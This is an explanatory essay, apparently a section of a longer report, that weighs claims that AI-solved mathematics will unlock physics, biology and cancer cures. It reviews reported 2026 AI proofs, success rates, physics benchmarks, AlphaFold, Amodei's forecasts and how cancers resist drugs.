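AI's papers do not always match its code. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches in work from several AI developers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found 38 in OpenAI's October release. In several cases, the paper described a different method from the one used in the code. Such a paper is a poor guide to the proof, but the theorem still holds. A mismatch is more serious if the code misstates the theorem.

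### What AI had solved when Ismail spoke

Quanta Magazine dates the first historically significant proof by an AI model to 20 May 2026. The proof concerns one of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number grows faster than that. Mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks.

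A few days later, a team at Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had settled nine more of Erdős's problems, with every proof in Lean, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is more than 50 years old. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected if any single link breaks has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt included an instruction not to give up.

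On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI model had disproved the **Jacobian conjecture**, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map reverses it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial map. The model found such a map, with determinant −2 everywhere, that sends three different points to the same place. It can't be reversed, because there is no way to tell which of the three points to return to.

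Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. A counterexample like this is easy to check by calculation, and someone had also verified it in Lean by the next morning. But Mathew told Roytburg that the result came without an explanation of why it works.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. One was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how tightly equal spheres can fit together in many dimensions. People prepared the papers with Astra's help, and the model translated every proof into Lean, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. OpenAI said the computing for the successful solutions cost roughly $2,000.

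**The Navier–Stokes problem.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by becoming infinitely fast at some point. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can break down in finite time under a suitable smooth external force.

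The run used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That equals about a century of nonstop work by one agent. Several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute subject expertise. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson put the computing cost at $15 million or more.

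The proof, which OpenAI's model verified in Lean, is 166 pages long. Seven weeks earlier, Buzzard had told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof.

People did more for this result than run the agents. The proof builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in recent years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also made significant progress with Alpöge in August. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. OpenAI gives a different account.

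OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 problems in roughly 700 papers; some problems probably have more than one paper.

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They also found that the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI ranked as the most important in mathematics.

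One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, a player gives each of many points one of a fixed set of colours. Some pairs of points have a rule under which the colour of one determines the colour the other needs. If every rule can hold at once, the player can easily find a solution by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there.

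Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard when almost all the rules, but not all, can hold at once. Under his conjecture, if there are enough colours and P does not equal NP, no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles in which 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which fewer than 1 percent can.

The result limits what efficient methods can guarantee for many practical problems. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum number of such links. The proof implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

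People found the proof very hard to read, though it has a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called its central construction "alien craziness". She also found that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She had always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues doubted it.

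Another result in the release, L = BPL, concerns computers with very little working memory, only enough to keep track of a few positions in their input. OpenAI's model proved that letting such a computer toss coins and act on the results doesn't allow it to solve any more problems. Few experts had doubted this, but a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

### What AI has proved since

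**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed this in 1859 while studying prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the function has a real part of exactly 1/2.

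The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error is below about 1.1 million. A computer can count the primes up to a trillion, but the hypothesis also implies a corresponding limit for every larger number.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the two released about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page introductory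 note by Alpöge, instead of a conventional paper.

AI had made partial progress before that by showing that the relevant zeros lie at most 3/8 away from Riemann's line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him on the evening before the announcement whether a full proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more.

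The Lean community certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a statement that experts had examined long before. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked both versions himself, and both passed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also provides a 265-page working guide for human readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, which the Lean code proves but the guide does not yet prove in readable form.

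**VP and VNP.** On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. The question comes down to two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Both formulas get longer for larger grids, and only the determinant's has minus signs. These signs allow a shortcut, so calculating the determinant of an n-by-n grid takes only about n³ steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps. For a 30-by-30 grid, that is about a billion steps, compared with about 27,000 for the determinant.

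In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication could calculate the permanent in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n. Both companies' models proved this, with Lean certificates, for all number systems except those in which adding and subtracting are the same. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's lower limit on the number of steps grows exponentially in (log n)^(4/3). That is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than 2^n, so the number of steps the permanent actually requires remains unknown.

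**Matrix multiplication.** A day later, OpenAI released an exact answer to a question from the 1960s about how quickly a computer can multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and others later reduced it to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and the November proof showed that no method can lower it further. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the November proof than by the October release. He had expected any proof of a limit above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving that P does not equal NP.

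Academic researchers have also obtained major results with publicly available models. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. They credit GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas. Their own work was to verify the proof and then make it simpler and clearer.

### The seven Millennium Prize problems

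The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problems in 2000. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026, based mainly on 陳's (2026) survey in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*.

| Problem | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is the space a kind of sphere? | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line? | Alpöge and Claude proved it |
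| Navier–Stokes | Can a smooth flow break down? | OpenAI proved that it can, with an outside force |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does a sound mathematical theory of certain forces exist, and must its lightest particle have mass? | OpenAI proved existence; the mass gap is open |
| P versus NP | Can a computer find every answer efficiently if it can check the answer efficiently? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how many independent solutions an elliptic curve has? | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
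| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomials come from simpler shapes inside them? | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |

The Navier–Stokes result answers the official question, which allows a proof of breakdown to use an outside force. Critics regard the result's specially designed force as a loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof without any force, but they had not yet released a crucial computer calculation.

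OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October, with a proof in Lean. Two weeks later, a panel of five chosen by the company and led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross accepted the proof but said they did not yet fully understand it.

P versus NP may be the most closely watched of the remaining problems. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. P versus NP is still open, because a method can take less than exponential time and still take more than any fixed power of the puzzle's size. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence that P does not equal NP from 97 to 95 percent, and the VP result raised it to 96. By 25 November he thought a proof was "not far".

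Nobody will receive prize money for the new results soon, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be formally published and accepted by mathematicians for at least two years. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends the institute's slow process, which depends on people understanding a proof as well as on the proof being correct.

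### How often AI fails

Results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, could give the impression that AI rarely fails. Epoch AI built it from hundreds of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Many would take a specialist hours or days, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems at its launch in November 2024. They had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

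Every FrontierMath problem already had a known answer, so existing methods could solve it, but nobody can be sure of that for an open problem. The success rate on open problems is much lower, and it is hard to measure because companies mostly publish what worked. OpenAI described its August results as "a selection". In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success.

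The best evidence comes from the October release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9 percent. That rate overstates the model's success because some of the results are not full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems (6 percent of those attempted), and solutions to special cases in another 27 percent. When the release appeared, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

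The rate also depends on which problems people choose. Someone could raise it by picking easier problems or lower it by picking only the most famous ones. OpenAI had reported 45 percent in an earlier announcement, five times the October rate.

AI may be able to solve a problem even if it fails on one attempt. The successful October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, while the Navier–Stokes run used thousands of agents for days. AI might solve some of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems with a similar effort, but trying them all at $15 million each would cost about $54 billion.

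### Where a larger search has not been enough

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows how AI can break records without answering the main question. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians want to find the solutions where x and y are both fractions. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

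In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28. He and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer, used Claude to reach 30 and then 31. By November, searchers had found three curves of rank at least 32 after trying roughly 10 billion billion candidates, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI.

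All the new curves came from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006 that finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. AI made the search much larger, and Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, found several other useful surfaces. But finding even a trillion more curves would not prove that ranks have no limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, a co-discoverer of one of the record curves, thinks a proof would take a "genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

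That judgment may not last, because the day after the column appeared on 19 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which decades of numerical searching had also failed to settle.

### Which kinds of "solving mathematics" the record supports

The record best supports the prediction that AI will become better than all human mathematicians at proving statements. People had already tried and failed to solve the problems in OpenAI's set, so even a 6 percent success rate is remarkable. OpenAI's model settled 234 major problems within six weeks of the start of its training, which no mathematician has done in a lifetime. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

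People helped with some of the largest results, which makes the comparison less clear. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the approach to Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge guided the early work on the Riemann hypothesis. But most of the October results needed only one prompt, which shows that AI can now do a great deal without such help.

The record gives much less support to Ismail's claim that AI will soon solve all hard problems. Suppose each new generation of models solved 9 percent of the problems that the previous ones had left. After ten generations, 39 percent of the original problems would still be open. If the success rate instead doubled with each generation, about 13 percent would remain after four generations, and the fifth would solve the rest. The second case assumes that AI can solve the hardest problems as readily as the others, which the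 record does not establish.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by giving its next model the same unsolved problems, about 3,600 in all, and publishing every failure. A second success rate well over 9 percent would show that AI was improving faster than the remaining problems were getting harder.

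## Whether solved mathematics would unlock physics and biology

Ismail's fourth premise, that solved mathematics will bring breakthroughs in physics and biology, could mean either of two things:

- **Mathematical results unlock science.** Physicists and biologists are stuck partly because they lack certain theorems, and they will move forward once AI proves them.
- **Mathematical ability carries over to science.** An AI that can prove hard theorems can also do good science, whether or not anyone uses the theorems.

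A long list of solved mathematical problems does not show that the results unlock science, or that the ability to solve them carries over to scientific work. Ismail would need examples of scientific problems held up by the lack of a proof to support the first claim, and tests of AI on scientific work to support the second.

This year's proofs suggest that scientists seldom wait for mathematics to be proved before they use it. Physicists had calculated with Yang–Mills theory for decades before OpenAI proved that it exists. Engineers design aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and they will keep doing so even though OpenAI has proved that an exact solution can break down.

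### When physics needed mathematics and when it needed a machine

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the best example of mathematics making a scientific theory possible. By 1912 Einstein suspected that gravity was a curvature of space and time, but he didn't know how to describe it mathematically. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which others had since developed into a practical method of calculation. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915.

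The example supports Ismail less than it seems. Riemann's geometry was almost 60 years old before a physicist had a use for it, and it did not lead Einstein straight to the answer. In his notes from 1912 and 1913, he considered equations very close to the final ones but rejected them because he wrongly thought they contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity. He also needed an observation to test the finished theory. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

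Better mathematics could have done little to speed up the discovery of the Higgs boson, because physicists had the theory but lacked the experiment. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed a field that gives other particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. The theory did not fix the new particle's mass, so physicists could not calculate exactly where to look. They found it 48 years later, in 2012, at about 133 times the mass of a proton, using a 27-kilometre accelerator near Geneva.

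### How well AI does physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, directly tests whether mathematical ability carries over to physics. It contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each has an answer that a program can check and that nobody could guess.

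One problem is to calculate when a certain kind of black hole starts to release information in a model universe with four dimensions. The expected solution starts from a published paper on the five-dimensional case. The AI has to adapt the equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them, and take care at points where they are ill-behaved. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

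With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without the web, both solved 46, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Progress has been fast. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly failed on its research-level problems.

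According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), Astra's score at first looked closer to 90 percent. When the researchers showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified mistakes in the human solutions instead, and the experts who had written them agreed. One of those experts, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always returns comments.

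The one problem that Astra and every other model failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. A scientist looking for the law behind a set of data faces a similar task. But the problem also involves a play on its own wording, and one failure is not enough to establish a general weakness.

The larger limitation is that the test leaves out important open problems and the work that comes before a calculation. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors to keep such problems for their own publications, so known techniques are enough to solve every problem in the set. In research, someone first has to build a theory, ask a good question of it and turn that question into something calculable.

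In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents do these earlier jobs less well. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting, but the agents rarely do this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents focus on details that people find dull. The researchers present these as impressions, not measurements, and think that AI might soon become excellent at independent research.

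*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested five models on what would follow if the assumptions of a published theory changed. Without outside sources, the models got between 19 and 74 percent of the problems entirely right. Most did better with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments.

### The quantum gravity proposal

Physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory, which describes the other known forces. The usual method treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and adds corrections one at a time. These corrections contain infinities that physicists cannot remove as they do for other forces.

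A proposed solution, Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), appeared on 25 November, six weeks after Ismail's talk. Chandrasekaran developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over months. Faisal (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that he is a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. OpenAI's chief executive and president both publicly praised the paper, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026).

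The construction has four steps:

1. Take a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that signals from one event can reach and from which signals can still reach a chosen later event.
2. Describe gravity by its values on the two light cones that form the diamond's boundary, where some of Einstein's equations become simple enough to solve exactly.
3. Turn the quantities that remain free into quantum ones.
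4. Join neighbouring diamonds by matching them where they meet.

Chandrasekaran argues that certain results are then finite, whereas the usual series of corrections would make them infinite. He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and he recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. The theory covers spacetime with no matter in it. He leaves open whether his requirements determine a single theory, since two versions could describe ordinary gravity identically and still predict different results for the same measurement.

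Other physicists objected within days. In *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, Mogni (2026) examined the argument that the number of states is finite. The argument uses a "clock" that measures how far light travels along the diamond's edge, and it limits the diamond's size by limiting the clock's reading. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni proved that the lowest possible reading grows without bound as the description of gravitational waves becomes finer. No state would then satisfy the limit. It is unknown whether the full theory has the same defect. Mogni concludes that Chandrasekaran has shown neither that such states exist nor that their number is finite.

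Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thinks the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them (*Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim, 2026). Of 21 obstacles, they judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' analysis, but he knows the field well enough to be confident of the overall verdict.

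科技日报's *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026) collected further reactions. The mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress in the paper. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer noted that it makes no new testable prediction. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought it made some progress, but that a similar paper might have received much less attention before AI.

Oppenheim expects more false alarms because physics has nothing like Lean. A proof checker could confirm that a physicist's equations follow from stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true of nature. For quantum gravity, the decisive experiments may be far beyond current technology. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at energies of about 10^19 gigaelectronvolts, roughly a million billion times the energy of collisions in the accelerator used to discover the Higgs boson.

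The episode therefore does little to show that mathematical ability carries over to building physical theories. It does not rule that out either, because a better model might succeed where this collaboration fell short. Oppenheim thinks one probably will eventually.

### Why proof plays little part in biology

Mathematicians can derive theorems from axioms without observing the world, but many central facts of biology do not follow from any axioms because they depend on accidents of evolution. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and each group either specifies a building block of proteins or marks where a protein ends. In most living things, the group TGA marks the end of a protein, but in human mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, it specifies a building block called tryptophan. Biologists learned this by studying mitochondria and could not have deduced it from general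 principles.

Biologists use a lot of mathematics, for example to compare genes and model epidemics, but it mostly helps them interpret measurements. If nobody has measured how a drug affects a certain kind of cell, a new theorem will not provide that data.

### What AlphaFold learned and what it leaves unknown

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI solving a hard problem in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids.

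It learned from a public archive of about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and from a huge collection of protein sequences from different species. If two positions in a chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other.

In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predictions, and two of the system's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did better than decades of attempts to calculate shapes from physical principles, and nobody had to prove a theorem about folding first. This supports the idea that AI can do science, but in a case where people had already collected the data and had a clear way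 to score the answers.

The predictions also have gaps. In DeepMind's first release for human proteins, confidence was high for 58 percent of the amino acids and very high for 36 percent. Many of the rest are in stretches that have no fixed shape. Each prediction also shows a single static shape, although many proteins work by moving.

Other unknowns matter more for medicine. A protein's shape does not reveal how much of it a cell makes, when, or what happens to the cell without it. A chemist might use AlphaFold to design a molecule that blocks a protein in a tumour. Someone would still have to test the molecule in cells, animals and eventually patients to find out whether blocking the protein kills the tumour and whether healthy organs need it.

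### AI-run laboratories and models of whole cells

AI can also help collect the missing data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 reactions, a test protein cost 40 percent less to make than in the best earlier result.

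This is real experimental work, and far more than a person could do by hand. It was easy to automate because the reactions fit into tiny wells and finish within hours, and the test protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield. A study of whether a cancer returns within five years of treatment has none of these features.

A good enough computer model of a cell would let researchers skip some experiments. The most complete simulation so far covers one of the simplest cells, a bacterium stripped down to 493 genes. In 2026 a team led from the University of Illinois published a simulation of the bacterium's full life cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth, DNA copying and division. The team built it from measured reaction rates and images of real cells. Even in this bacterium, biologists do not know what dozens of the genes do. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and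 its behavior depends on the tissue around it.

Another approach trains AI on measurements from millions of cells to predict what happens when a gene is switched off or made more active. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with very simple methods. None of the models predicted the effects of changing two genes at once better than a method that just added up the effects of changing each gene alone. Newer models may have improved, but the result is a reason not to assume that AlphaFold's success will be repeated for whole cells.

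### What limits progress when intelligence is plentiful

The most detailed argument for very fast progress in biology comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The head of Anthropic, who used to do research in biology, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and that can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would still hold it back. He lists five factors:

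- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far more capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
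- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, because AI could invent better instruments or find ways to replace slow animal experiments. He predicts that such AI would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Amodei bases that number on a small group of discoveries. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major new tool or technique a year. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of the natural version since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. Amodei observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. He infers that talent is scarcer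 than laboratory time, and that many more such discoveries could be made by someone clever enough to see the connection. He rejects a hundredfold speed-up because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

In Amodei's account, general intelligence would lead to a cure through better experiments, and none of the tools he lists is a theorem. His route therefore requires AI's ability to carry over to science, but it does not require solved mathematics.

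The CRISPR example looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. Biologists know of many natural oddities, and most never become tools. An AI in 1990 might have proposed a hundred uses for such oddities, but laboratories would still have had to find out which worked.

The tenfold figure also requires much less time waiting for experiments. If experiments that must follow one another take up half of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law, instant thinking can only double the project's speed. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to cut the time for those experiments to a fifth. Amodei argues that most major discoveries do not depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue many at once. That would increase the number of discoveries each year, but it would not shorten a long chain of experiments.

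Drug-company executives and medical experts argue, more practically, that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. He assumes that further gains in intelligence will matter less and less, but they see no reason to be confident that the limits he lists would hold back a much smarter AI.

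In September 2026, after Claude helped to find a molecular machine that may work as a new kind of gene editor, Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). His condition is that people apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development (界面新闻, 2026, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*).

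In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went further in a video for investors before the company's share sale. He said cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could all be things of the past in less than ten years, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). In his 2024 essay, he had written that he seldom discussed the benefits of AI, partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

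The target date has hardly moved since the 2024 essay, whose fastest timetable had the advances arriving in seven to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. Five to ten years from September 2026 gives the same range. But the essay counted from the arrival of the "country of geniuses", which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. If it arrives in 2028 instead, his original reasoning would put the end of most diseases between 2033 and 2038.

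## What curing cancer would take

Ismail's fifth premise is that breakthroughs in physics and biology will make cancer curable. Cancer is a group of several hundred diseases in which cells multiply out of control and can spread through the body. Doctors usually name a cancer after the organ where it starts, but two people with lung cancer can have different mutations and need different drugs.

One cure for all cancers would have to attack something that every cancer cell needs and healthy cells can do without, and nobody has found such a weakness. Curing cancer will therefore probably require many cures, each for one cancer or a small group of them.

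### What counts as a cure

People use several measures of success against cancer as if they were the same:

- **Cure** means that no cancer cell able to grow back is left in the body. Doctors can't observe this directly, so they infer it from years without a relapse. Statisticians consider a group of patients cured once its death rate falls to that of similar people who never had the disease.
- **Remission** means that the signs of cancer have shrunk or disappeared. In complete remission, tests find no cancer at all, but a scan can miss a cluster of millions of cells.
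- **Five-year survival** is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, usually adjusted for deaths from other causes.
- **The death rate** is the number of people per 100,000 who die of cancer each year, adjusted for the age of the population.

In the United States, five-year survival for all cancers combined is 70 percent, and the death rate fell by 34 percent between 1991 and 2023. Even so, more than 600,000 Americans are likely to die of cancer in 2026, according to American Cancer Society figures in *The Oncology Advantage* (Giani, 2026).

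Neither percentage is a cure rate. Some patients who survive five years die of the same cancer later. Earlier diagnosis can also raise five-year survival without delaying any deaths. A woman who learns at 67 that she has cancer and dies of it at 70 doesn't count as a five-year survivor, but she would if screening had found the cancer at 64 and she had still died at 70. The death rate avoids that problem, but it also falls when fewer people get cancer, and much of the American decline came from people giving up smoking.

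### Why treated cancers come back

A tumour large enough to show on a scan may contain a billion cells, which differ from one another because cells make copying errors when they divide. Suppose one cell in 10 million has a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. A billion-cell tumour would then contain about 100 such cells before treatment starts. The drug kills the other cells, the patient goes into remission, and the surviving cells grow into a new tumour that the drug can't stop.

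Combining drugs improves the odds. If one cell in 10 million also resists a second drug, for an unrelated reason, only one in 100 trillion resists both. The chance that a billion-cell tumour contains such a cell is about one in 100,000. The real odds are much worse, because a single change can protect a cell from several drugs and patients can tolerate only so much treatment at once.

Tumours can become resistant in many ways to drugs against KRAS, a protein that drives growth in many cancers. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes patients whose tumours returned during treatment. In some tumours, the pocket where the drug attaches had changed. Others had acquired a different KRAS mutation that the drug doesn't bind to, or had activated another growth signal. Several of these changes often appeared in the same patient.

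AI could do more here than design a single molecule. The mutations that could block a drug are few enough to list, so researchers can calculate which would stop the drug from attaching while leaving the protein able to work. They can then design a drug that works against all the likely variants, and AI can suggest a second drug to block the remaining routes to resistance. Stańczak and Niazi think AI would help patients most by planning whole courses of treatment that adapt as the tumour changes, but researchers have hardly begun to use it for that.

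### A cancer that doctors usually cure and one they seldom do

The treatment of testicular cancer is a good example of a cure. In the early 1970s, most men died once the disease had spread. In 1974 the American oncologist Lawrence Einhorn began treating patients with cisplatin, a platinum compound, and two other drugs. Doctors now cure most men even after the cancer has spread, and five-year survival for testicular cancer in the United States is about 95 percent.

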